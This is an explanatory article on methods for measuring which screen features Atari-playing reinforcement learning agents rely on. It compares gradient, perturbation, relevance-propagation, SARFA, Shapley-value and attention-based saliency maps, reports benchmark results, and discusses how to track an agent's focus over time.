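# How the input features a game-playing agent relies on change over time

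## Game-playing agents, their inputs and what it means to rely on one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Video games are a standard test for the method. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from little more than the screen image and the changes in the score. A game screen may show a ball, paddles, walls and a score, and an agent need not use all of them. It may use the ball at one moment and its own paddle at the next, and what it uses may also change as it learns.

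Researchers study this because an agent can earn a high score using a cue that later fails. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on ordinary Atari games and tested them on altered versions, most of them meant to be easier. Human players improved on 13 of 15 such versions, while the agents' scores dropped severely on most. The agents' scores on the original games had not revealed this weakness.

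### An agent that plays Pong

Pong is a simple table tennis game that researchers still use as a controlled setting. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page describes a version in which the agent controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left. Each side tries to get the ball past the other. Each screen image, called a frame, is 210 by 160 coloured pixels, and the console produces 60 frames a second. An action is one of six joystick commands, but several have the same effect, so the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still. The reward is the change in the score, which is plus one when the ball passes the opponent and minus one when it passes the agent. An episode is one full game, which in Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points.

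The network doesn't need the full image, so Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, then shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), their agent also used only one frame in every three or four, depending on the game, and repeated its last action during the skipped frames.

A neural network chooses the agent's actions. It is a long chain of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine the output for a given image. The policy, or actor, is the part of the agent that turns the input into probabilities or scores for the actions. Many agents also have a value estimate, or critic, which predicts future reward from the present situation and gives less weight to rewards further in the future. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used a discount factor of 0.99 per step in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, so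 a point won 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

Three families of agent account for most of the research on Atari focus, and they differ in how they learn.

- DQN (deep Q-network), the agent of Mnih and colleagues, has no separate policy. Its network gives every action a score, the Q-value, which estimates the discounted reward to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. With six actions there are six scores, as in the code that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints, and the agent takes the action with the largest, apart from some random moves for exploration. In training, the algorithm nudges each score towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′): the reward just received plus the discounted best score in the situation that followed. It draws its examples at random from a store of past play.
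- A3C and A2C (both short for forms of "advantage actor-critic") train a policy and a value estimate together. An action becomes more probable if more reward follows than the critic predicted and less probable if less does, while the critic's prediction moves towards the reward that came. In A3C several copies of the agent play side by side and update shared weights independently; in A2C they update in step.
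- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is also an actor-critic method, with a limit on how far one round of updates can usefully push the policy.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that one Pong screen shows where the ball is but not its velocity, and a player needs to know which way the ball is travelling to place the paddle well. DQN addresses this with a frame stack, in which the network receives the last four frames together as one input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers, or about 28,000. The alternative is recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network keeps and updates at each step. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with a recurrent memory called an LSTM and fed the network one frame at a time. On average over nine games, it scored about as well as the version with a frame stack. The A3C agents of Greydanus and colleagues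 also receive one frame at a time and have an LSTM.

Training usually starts from random weights and runs for millions of frames. Most of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had trained on 200 million frames per game, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Researchers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training and use it later to run the agent exactly as it was at that stage. Checkpoints of finished agents are also shared publicly, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) used a public checkpoint of a PPO agent for its Pong experiments. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so agents that differ only in their seed are repeats of one experiment.

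### Reliance as a counterfactual

A feature is a part of the input. For an agent that plays from pixels, it may be a patch of the image or an object on the screen. The Atari software can also supply the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of pixels, and some researchers give their agents a list of objects with coordinates. In these cases, a feature may be a single number.

An agent relies on a feature at a given moment if changing or removing that feature alone would change the agent's output or behaviour. The larger the change in output or behaviour, the more the agent relies on the feature.

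Whether an agent relies on a feature depends on which output *f* stands for. If a change to the image lowers all six of a DQN agent's scores by the same amount, the same action still has the largest score, so the paddle moves as before. The policy and the value estimate can also differ in how much they rely on a feature. Once the ball has passed the agent's paddle, the critic's output may still depend strongly on the ball's position, because the agent is about to lose the point, even though no action can now prevent the loss.

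The content of *x*′ matters just as much. A tester can blur the ball, paint it over or move it elsewhere, and each change tests something different. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes editing pixels from editing the game. An edit to the pixels, here called a perturbation, can produce an image that the game would never draw, and the network's response to such an image may reveal little about normal play. An intervention changes the state of the game, such as an object's position, and lets the game draw the result.

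If two features carry the same information and the agent can use either, removing only one of them changes nothing. A test that removes one feature at a time would therefore find no reliance on the pair. Games have many such duplicates, so a null result for one feature is weaker evidence than a clear change.

### Visible, useful, marked, relied on

A feature can be visible on the screen, useful for the task or marked by a saliency map without the agent relying on it. A saliency map gives each part of the input a score that estimates how strongly that part influences a chosen output of the network, usually shown as a coloured overlay on the frame. A single frame of Pong is enough to show how these three properties, which are easily confused with reliance, differ from it.

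In one example frame, the ball is halfway across the court and heading for the agent's paddle on the right. The computer's paddle is on the left, at nearly the same height as the ball, and the two scores are at the top of the screen.

The score digits are as visible as anything in the frame, but they give no help in deciding where the paddle should go. Visibility to a person does not even guarantee that a feature reaches the network, since a crop to the playing area can cut the digits off. The ball's velocity is the reverse case. The agent needs it, and this frame does not contain it. Presence on the screen does not imply use either. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page warns that Atari games are entirely deterministic, so that an agent can in principle score very well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen altogether. (The usual remedy is to make the game repeat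 the previous action at random a quarter of the time.)

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that saliency maps for PPO and DQN agents marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. Greydanus and colleagues show a frame much like the one described here, from an A3C agent, in which the map marks the agent's own paddle and very little else, "not even the ball". The ball is clearly useful in both cases, and its absence from the second map does not prove that the A3C agent could play without it, because the agent's memory may already hold the ball's path.

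An agent can rely on the computer's paddle in Pong even though it is possible to play well without that input. When Delfosse and colleagues made the paddle invisible while it went on playing, their agents fell to the level of random play. Yet a different kind of agent, which works from a list of objects, learned to play well with the opponent removed from the list. The computer's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the two correlate above 99 per cent and the paddle can stand in for the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the same suspicion about agents trained in a home-made Pong against an opponent that always tracks the ball.

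Blüml and colleagues go further and write that the agent uses the computer's paddle to estimate the ball's height, instead of attending to all the relevant objects. Hiding the paddle cannot establish this, because it shows that play depends on the paddle but not how far it also depends on the ball.

### Two meanings of "attention"

Researchers in this field often write that an agent "attends to" the ball or "pays attention to" its paddle when they mean that a saliency map marks those places. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and all 46 treated the marked areas as a stand-in for what the agent was focusing on. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) also use "attention" this way in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their "attention profile" adds up the saliency on each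 object and averages it over a set of inputs, so that one object's share of the total can grow as another's shrinks. They state that a high rank in this profile does not by itself establish that the policy uses the feature.

"Attention" has a second, technical meaning. Some networks contain an attention module, which computes a weight for each part of the image and multiplies the network's internal representation of that part by the weight before passing the result to later layers. These weights are part of the calculation that produces the action. A saliency map, by contrast, is computed separately by a researcher to analyze a network, and can describe one with no attention module, such as the standard DQN. Even a large attention weight doesn't show that the agent relies on that part of the image, since the later layers may not use it.

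"Focus" is a more neutral word for what a saliency map marks, because it doesn't imply that the agent relies on the marked feature. Tests are needed to determine whether it does.

### Three time scales

A sentence such as "the agent shifts its focus to the ball" can describe a change within one rally, a difference between two agents' play, or a step in learning, and each of these has different causes.

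A trained agent's weights stay fixed during an episode, so a DQN agent that receives the same four frames again computes the same six scores. If an agent relies on the ball now and on its paddle half a second later, the shift must come from a change in its input or, if it has recurrent memory, in the contents of that memory. Such shifts can be fast, since an agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second.

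Comparing different episodes or games can show whether a pattern seen once is typical. The same agent may meet other situations in its next episode, and two agents trained with different seeds or different algorithms, such as DQN and PPO, may reach the same score by different means. A few frames from a single agent cannot show whether a pattern holds across these cases, which is why Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm for their Atari comparison.

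An agent's weights change during training, and researchers follow this by testing a series of checkpoints. As the policy changes, so do the frames the agent encounters. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that comes to prefer moving right instead of left and then fills its own training data with situations from the right-hand side. Two checkpoints, each examined on its own games, could therefore differ in focus merely because they play through different situations. Beylier and colleagues avoid this by showing every checkpoint the same fixed set of inputs, so any change in the profile must come from the weights. However, an early checkpoint then has to respond to positions that its own poor play might rarely or never have reached.

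## Measuring which parts of a single frame matter

To track which inputs an agent relies on over time, researchers first need to measure how much each part of a single input matters. Most methods take a trained network with fixed weights, one input *x* and one output *f*(*x*), such as the score of an action or the value estimate. They return a number for every pixel, patch or object. Two methods can give quite different numbers for the same frame without either being wrong, because they change the input in different ways and read different outputs.

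### Gradients

Gradient saliency, or Jacobian saliency, uses calculus. The score of pixel *i* is ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that pixel becomes slightly brighter. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, derive it from a linear approximation. Close to a given screen *s*₀, the score of an action is roughly

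*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *w*ᵀ*s* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*Q*(*s*, *a*)/∂*s* at *s*₀.

Each entry of *w* is the weight of one pixel in this approximation, so a small change to a pixel with a large weight is enough to move the score. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all 28,000 numbers in a frame stack, so the method takes very little compute.

The approximation holds only for small changes. If the output is flat around the current frame and drops sharply once the ball disappears, the ball's gradient is close to zero even though the agent needs the ball. Greydanus and colleagues also object that the change that increases an output fastest often has no physical meaning and leads away from anything that looks like a real frame. They found gradient maps hard to read as well, although such a map can still describe the network accurately. A variant called SmoothGrad removes some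 of the speckle by averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

### Blurring a patch or hiding an object

Perturbation methods make a larger change to the input and measure what happens to the output. The method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs one small region of the current frame *I* at a time. For a region centred on pixel (*i*, *j*), the altered frame is

Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*) = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A* ⊙ *M*.

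*A* is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. *M* is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that is strongest at (*i*, *j*) and fades out with a standard deviation of five pixels. The resulting frame is blurred near the chosen point and normal elsewhere. If the ball is there, its pixels spread out and the network gets less precise information about its position. Earlier frames are unchanged, so the network's memory can still hold information about the ball's past path.

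The network then processes both versions of the frame. Its policy first computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the logits *u*, summed over all the actions:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖*u*(*I*) − *u*(Φ)‖².

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. They used the same formula for the value estimate *V*, ½ (*V*(*I*) − *V*(Φ))², so every frame has one map for the actor and another for the critic.

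Scoring every pixel in one of their 80 by 80 frames would take 6,400 runs of the network, so they scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and enlarged the coarse map to full size.

The squaring in the formulas removes the sign, so a map does not show whether the blur made an action more or less attractive. If a blur lowers all the logits by the same amount, the location gets a positive score even though the probabilities have not changed. Blurring an area of uniform colour leaves it unchanged, so an empty stretch of court scores zero even if the agent depends on its being empty.

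Iyer and colleagues score whole objects. Their program finds each object by sliding a small template picture across the screen, then paints over the object with the background colour to produce a new screen *s*ₒ. The object's score is

*w* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*ₒ, *a*).

This method keeps the sign of *w*. A positive *w* means the action's expected reward falls when the object disappears, and Iyer and colleagues call such an object "good". A negative *w* marks a "bad" object, which might be an enemy. The computation grows with the number of objects, which is usually small, but someone has to supply the templates, and any object without one gets no score.

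Iyer and colleagues also tested whether people could use these maps. Forty participants watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of object maps came from the clip they had just seen. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't require altering the frame. It treats the output *f*(*x*) as an amount of "relevance" and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. In the simplest version, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron has relevance 10 and its inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1, it passes back those amounts.

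The conservation rule requires that nothing disappears or appears on the way, so the relevance in every layer has the same total:

Σᵢ *R*ᵢ = *f*(*x*).

Because of this rule, it makes sense to add up the relevance of each object's pixels and compare the totals, which is how Beylier and colleagues build their attention profile. They chose LRP as their main method because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and it needs far fewer network runs than perturbation. They repeated their key results with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation.

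Conservation fixes only the sum of the relevance scores, and many ways of dividing *f*(*x*) among the inputs satisfy it. LRP has several propagation rules, which treat negative contributions differently. LRP also requires access to the network's internals, whereas perturbation methods need only its inputs and outputs.

### SARFA and the chosen action

A feature can affect an agent's scores but have little to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess, in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so the blur formula and the object formula both mark it as important. Removing one of the black pawns makes a different bishop move more attractive but leaves the value of the chosen move unchanged. The blur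 formula marks this pawn as important too, because the policy as a whole changes.

Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), is meant to give both pieces a low score. It has three steps.

1. Convert the action scores into shares with a softmax, *P*(*s*, *â*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *â*) / Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *â* is the chosen action. Remove the feature to get *s*′ and compute the loss in the chosen action's share, Δ*p* = *P*(*s*, *â*) − *P*(*s*′, *â*).
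2. Leave out the chosen action and compute the shares of the remaining actions, before and after the removal. Measure how far the two sets of shares differ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 for identical sets and has no upper limit. Then set *K* = 1/(1 + *D*), which is 1 if the other actions kept their relative standing and approaches 0 as they shift.
3. Combine the two numbers with a harmonic mean, *S* = 2*K*Δ*p*/(*K* + Δ*p*), which is low whenever either of them is low.

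A small invented example shows how much the choice of formula matters. An agent in Pong has the scores up 2, stay 1 and down 0, so it moves up. Removing some feature could change these scores in different ways:

| Effect of removing the feature | Blur formula | Object formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores fall by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only "up" changes, from 2 to 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
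| Only "down" changes, from 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |

When all the scores fall together, the agent's choice does not change, and only SARFA gives zero. When "down" rises to 2, it ties with "up" and the agent may well move down instead, yet the object formula gives zero because the score of "up" has not changed. Without its penalty for disturbing the other actions, SARFA would give 0.39 in this case, so the penalty is small here.

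The softmax makes SARFA sensitive to the scale of the action scores. If the chosen action leads by 20 points, its share is practically 1, and a feature whose perturbation reduces the lead to 10 gets a saliency score near zero.

Puri and colleagues tested their maps on 40 chess players, who solved 57 per cent of a set of puzzles without a map and 72 per cent with a SARFA map. They did worse than with no map when given maps from the blur formula (41 per cent) or the object formula (25 per cent). These results show how useful the maps are to people, but they don't establish that a map matches what happens inside an agent. Most of the chess maps explain Stockfish, which searches through possible moves and did not learn by reinforcement.

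Puri and colleagues list several limits of their method, SARFA. It removes features, so it cannot show that an empty square was important. Removing some features creates impossible situations, such as a game of Pong without a paddle. SARFA also scores each feature separately, which they say may produce incorrect saliency maps when features depend on one another.

### When two cues carry the same information

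That last limit applies to every method that removes one feature at a time. Suppose an agent's score for moving up is max(ball cue, opponent cue). The ball cue is 1 when the ball's position favours moving up, and the opponent cue is 1 when the computer's paddle position favours it. In this example frame, both cues are 1, and removing a cue sets it to 0.

With both cues present, the score is max(1, 1) = 1. Removing only the ball cue gives max(0, 1) = 1, and removing only the opponent cue also gives 1, so each cue gets a saliency of 0. The map would be blank for both cues, even though they alone determine the action and removing both drops the score to 0.

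Gradients have a similar problem. If the ball cue were 1 and the opponent cue 0.99, the gradient would be 1 for the ball and 0 for the opponent, because only the ball cue would change the score if adjusted slightly. Yet removing the ball would lower the score by only 0.01.

The Shapley value deals with such cases by testing every combination. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly among the participants. Here the participants are features, and *v*(*C*) stands for the output when only the features in the set *C* are known. The credit for feature *i*, out of *n* features, is

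φᵢ = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*)],

where the sum runs over every set *C* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *C* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a feature adds when the features arrive one by one in random order.

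The ball cue and the opponent cue can be added in two orders. In either order, the first cue raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each cue adds 0.5 on average.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, base their case for the method on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the difference between the output with all features known and with none known.
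- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- Nullity: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if two outputs are combined with fixed weights, the credits combine in the same way.

The Shapley value is the only division of credit that satisfies all of them. In the example, the credits of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to the full change of 1, while the one-at-a-time scores add up to 0 and violate efficiency.

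A Shapley value of 0.5 for the ball doesn't show whether the agent could manage without it. If the action score were min(ball cue, opponent cue), the agent would need both cues, and removing either would lower the score by a full point. Each cue's Shapley value would again be 0.5. To find out whether the agent needs the ball, one has to look at the separate values of *v*(*C*), or hide the ball and see how the score changes.

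### What it means for a feature to be unknown

In the example, a removed cue counted as 0. A real network needs a complete input, so a researcher has to decide what to put in place of the removed features. The two common solutions both average over many inputs.

The conditional version averages the output over situations in which the known features have their current values. The marginal version keeps the known features and fills in the rest from randomly chosen situations, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. The marginal version always gives zero credit to a feature the network never uses, but the conditional version can give such a feature credit just because it is correlated with one the network does use.

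For Pong this difference is large. Because the computer's paddle tracks the ball, the conditional version would credit the paddle even if the agent ignored the paddle. The marginal version would avoid this but would run the network on screens with the ball at the top and the computer's paddle at the bottom, which hardly ever occur. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version. They argue that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, and that a network's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. But the credit then reflects what a feature reveals about the action, which is not the same as how much the agent relies on that feature.

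They illustrate the effect with a self-driving car that turns right at a junction, where a road sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. If the car would follow the arrow whenever it could see it and choose at random otherwise, the arrow gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For the same turn, averaging over the two junctions on the car's route instead gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each, because the distance alone identifies the junction.

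### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues also separate three things that a feature can influence, and Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper of November 2025, give each its own version of *v*(*C*) for a state *s*:

- For behaviour, *v*(*C*) is the probability of the action, averaged over states that share the known features: E[π(*S*, *a*) | *S*ᶜ = *s*ᶜ].
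- For outcomes, *v*(*C*) is the reward the agent would actually go on to collect if it had to act on the known features alone in state *s* and could see everything in all other states.
- For predictions, *v*(*C*) is the value estimate, averaged in the same way as the action probability: E[*v̂*(*S*) | *S*ᶜ = *s*ᶜ].

The road signs show that a feature can influence an agent's behaviour without influencing the outcome. At the first junction, the arrow influences the car's behaviour, but both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes, so the expected reward is 8 whatever the car can see. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. If the car depends on the arrow, its expected reward is 9 with the arrow and 4 without it, so the arrow gets a credit of 5.

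Under this scheme, the critic maps of Greydanus and colleagues explain predictions. A critic map that marks the ball shows that blurring the ball would change the agent's prediction, but it doesn't show that the agent would lose points.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because *n* features form 2ⁿ sets. Four objects in Pong would form 16 sets, but 256 patches of a frame would form about 10⁷⁷. Each *v*(*C*) is also an average over the states of the game. FastSVERL, a method by Beechey and Şimşek, replaces both parts of the calculation with neural networks.

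The first network learns *v*(*C*). During training, it receives a state with some features hidden and predicts the probability that the agent gives to an action. Many states look identical once some features are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average probability across those states, which is the conditional *v*(*C*). The second network outputs a credit for every feature. It learns to make the credits in any set *C* add up as nearly as possible to *v*(*C*) − *v*(∅), where ∅ is the set with no known features. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally across the features so that the credits add up to the right total. After training, explaining a new state takes one pass through the second network.

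Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough for exact calculation. The average squared error fell below 0.01. In larger versions, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training remained stable and took a similar number of updates across versions, but there were no exact values to compare with. A variant that replaces the first network with single random samples halved the training time in the small game. A screen of pixels is a much harder case than Mastermind's short list of features. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous state spaces as an open problem, because an agent's stored experience covers them only thinly.

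### Attention modules

An alternative is to build the map into the agent. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) adds an attention module between the layers that process the image and the layers that choose the action. The module learns a weight for each region during normal training. The map shades the part of the screen that each region covers according to its weight.

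The experiments used PPO agents trained on six Atari games with five seeds each. The "Sparse" version of the network scored about as well as the same network without the module, for example 624 against 618 in Breakout and 6,634 against 6,949 in BeamRider. Its maps are coarse. A "Dense" version gave sharper maps but lower scores.

The module doesn't lower the agent's score, but it has to be part of the agent during training. Anyone who wants such a map of an existing agent must train a new agent, and the map then describes that new agent.

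### A benchmark of five perturbation methods

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) compared five perturbation methods to see which maps reflect the network best. They tested four DQN agents, one each for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, on 1,000 game states per agent. Two of the methods were SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, which they call Noise Sensitivity. The other three came from research on image classifiers.

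- Occlusion Sensitivity covers a small square with a plain colour and records the fall in the chosen action's score, *q*(*I*) − *q*(*I*′). This is the object formula applied to squares.
- RISE covers the frame with thousands of random masks *M*ₖ and gives each pixel the average score of the frames in which it stayed visible: *S*(λ) = (1/*pN*) Σₖ *q*(*I* ⊙ *M*ₖ) *M*ₖ(λ), for pixel λ, *N* masks and a probability *p* that a mask leaves a pixel visible.
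- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the action's score from the patches that remain. The weights of that model are the map.

RISE and LIME remove several parts of the frame at once, so they can detect some redundancy. In the two-cue example, if each cue is visible in half of the masks, RISE gives both cues a score of 1 and an irrelevant feature a score of 0.75.

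Huber and colleagues first ran tests known as sanity checks. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and drew a new map after each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. They compared the old and new maps using three standard measures of image similarity.

Most methods passed, but the blur method did not do well. Its maps hardly depended on the weights of the output layer, which turns the network's internal representation into action scores. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find the cause. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made little difference. Changing the formula to measure only the change in the chosen action's score greatly increased the dependence on the output layer. The problem was therefore that the original formula added up squared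 changes over all the actions. Huber and colleagues think that this sum captures a general disturbance in the outputs instead of anything specific to the decision. Maps made with the original formula may therefore reveal less about an agent's choice of action than they appear to. However, the test used DQN agents, while Greydanus and colleagues applied their formula to the policy logits of A3C agents.

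LIME failed on one of the three similarity measures, but this probably doesn't indicate a problem with LIME. It uses the same patches before and after the weights change, and that measure responds to the edges between the patches.

The next test, insertion, starts with a frame that is entirely black or random noise and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, beginning with those the saliency map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the network's output recovers quickly and the area under its curve is large.

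Huber and colleagues measured two outputs because a DQN agent's score for an action combines how good the situation is with how much better or worse that action is than the others. If the scores are 50.2 for up, 50.0 for stay and 49.8 for down, nearly all of each score reflects the situation, and only the small differences affect the choice. For the state value, they used the action's score *q*(*I*, *a*) divided by its score on the original frame. For the choice of action, they used the advantage, which is the action's score minus the average score of all actions.

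The table gives the mean areas for the tests that start from a black frame, with the state value before the slash and the advantage after it. Higher is better. The LIME row uses SLIC, one of the three methods tested for forming patches, and the last row is for maps of random numbers.

| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black) | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
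| Blur | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| SARFA (black) | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| RISE | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
| LIME (SLIC) | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
| Random map | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

SARFA has the best result for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME beats it. For the state value, occlusion leads in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME leads in the other two. The formulas largely explain these results. SARFA's softmax cancels any change that shifts all the scores by the same amount, so SARFA misses features that matter only for the state value. Occlusion uses the raw score, in which the state value usually dominates. For example, the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected never marked the score display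 in Ms. Pac-Man, while maps from the other methods often did.

The rankings changed when the test started from random noise. Black occlusion fell to 0.54 on the state value in Ms. Pac-Man, below the 0.85 of a random map. Occlusion with grey squares reached 2.98 on the same test, but only 0.32 when the test started from a black frame. Similarly, switching SARFA from black circles to blurring raised its advantage result in Ms. Pac-Man from −0.74 to 1.12 on the noise test and lowered it from 1.70 to 0.23 on the black-frame test. No method did well on all the tests. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, none of the methods in the main comparison beat a random map on the advantage in the noise test.

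How well a method scores therefore depends partly on whether it hides pixels the same way the test does. Huber and colleagues had also tuned each method's settings on the insertion test, which favours high scores. The test frames also look very different from normal play, and the agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely hidden frame than to the original. Because there was only one agent per game and results varied widely between states, the table is stronger evidence that the methods measure different things than that any one method is best overall.

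Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to know before choosing a method. On a black background, SARFA with black circles is suited to finding objects whose presence affected the choice of action, and black occlusion is suited to finding those that affected the state value. They also warn against adjusting the settings until a map looks reasonable, because the map may then be convincing without showing what the network relies on.

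Computation time also limits the choice of method. Occlusion took about 11 seconds per map with one-pixel squares and 2.8 seconds with two-pixel squares, while the slowest version of LIME took up to 34 seconds. Even at three seconds per map, the limit Huber and colleagues set for their final comparison, 1,000 frames take 50 minutes.

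## Following reliance from one moment to the next

A trained network's weights stay fixed during play, so the saliency map of an agent without memory can change within an episode only if the input changes. If the map's focus shifts from the ball to the paddle, the same fixed calculation is sensitive to the ball in some situations and to the paddle in others. Atrey and colleagues use this in their tests of agents without memory, and warn that repeated tests would work less well on recurrent agents, which can carry over information from earlier tests.

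Two maps from different moments can differ in four ways:

- The same object is in a new place. The ball crosses the court and the bright patch on the map moves with it. Many pixels change their scores, yet the agent may rely on the ball as much as before.
- A different object takes over. The map marks the ball while it approaches and the computer's paddle once the ball flies away.
- Overall sensitivity rises or falls. While the ball is far away, hiding any object may barely affect the action scores. As it comes closer, all the objects may become more important together.
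- Training has changed the network. Two checkpoints can then give different maps for an identical frame.

A map can also jump because it explains a different output. The object formula and SARFA both explain the score of the chosen action, so if the agent moves up in one frame and stays still in the next, the first map explains the score for "up" and the second explains the score for "stay". These two scores may depend on different objects within each frame, so the map can jump even if what each score depends on hasn't changed. Computing every map for the same action avoids this problem.

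### Saliency videos and object time series

The most direct way to follow changes in an agent's focus is a saliency video, which overlays a new saliency map on every frame of a recorded game. Greydanus and colleagues made such videos of their A3C agents. Each map takes 256 network runs and an agent makes 15 decisions a second, so mapping one minute of play takes about 230,000 runs.

The brightness scale affects what a viewer sees. If the software rescales each map so that its highest score is always fully bright, the viewer can't see a fall in overall sensitivity. If it uses one scale for the whole episode, moments of low sensitivity look blank even when one object clearly matters more than the others. Viewers also remember striking moments better than ordinary ones. Atrey and colleagues deliberately used videos this way, watching several episodes and noting "atypical, interesting or popular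 behaviors" as ideas to test.

To test an idea, they turn the video into a curve for each object. They use ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that supplies each object's exact position. At every time step *t*, they draw a box *B* around object *o* and average the saliency *S* of the pixels inside it:

*s*ₒ(*t*) = (1/|*B*|) Σ *S*ₜ(*p*), summed over the pixels *p* in *B*.

The box moves with the object, so the curve stays flat if the network merely tracks the object to a new place.

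Their examples come from Amidar, a game in which the player walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. Watching the game, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. They recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, using boxes of 7 by 7 pixels. One enemy's saliency rose as it came closer (correlation between distance and saliency −0.275), but another's fell (0.119). The fitted slopes were close to zero for all five, and Atrey and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial relationship. Neighbouring frames are also very similar, so 1,000 of them provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent observations.

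Averaging over several games can distort a curve. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box for the score display and averaged it across 50 runs over the first 1,000 time steps. When an agent died early, they counted its saliency as zero from then on. If 10 of 50 equally sensitive agents had died by some step, the average would be a fifth lower, even though the remaining 40 relied on the display as much as before.

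The size of the box also affects the mean saliency. If a ball has four pixels that each score 8 and the court around it scores 0, the mean in a 7 by 7 box is 32/49, or about 0.65. A larger object with the same score per pixel would fill more of the box and have a higher curve. When two objects are close together, each box also includes saliency from the other object. An enemy could then seem more salient near the player simply because the player's pixels are salient.

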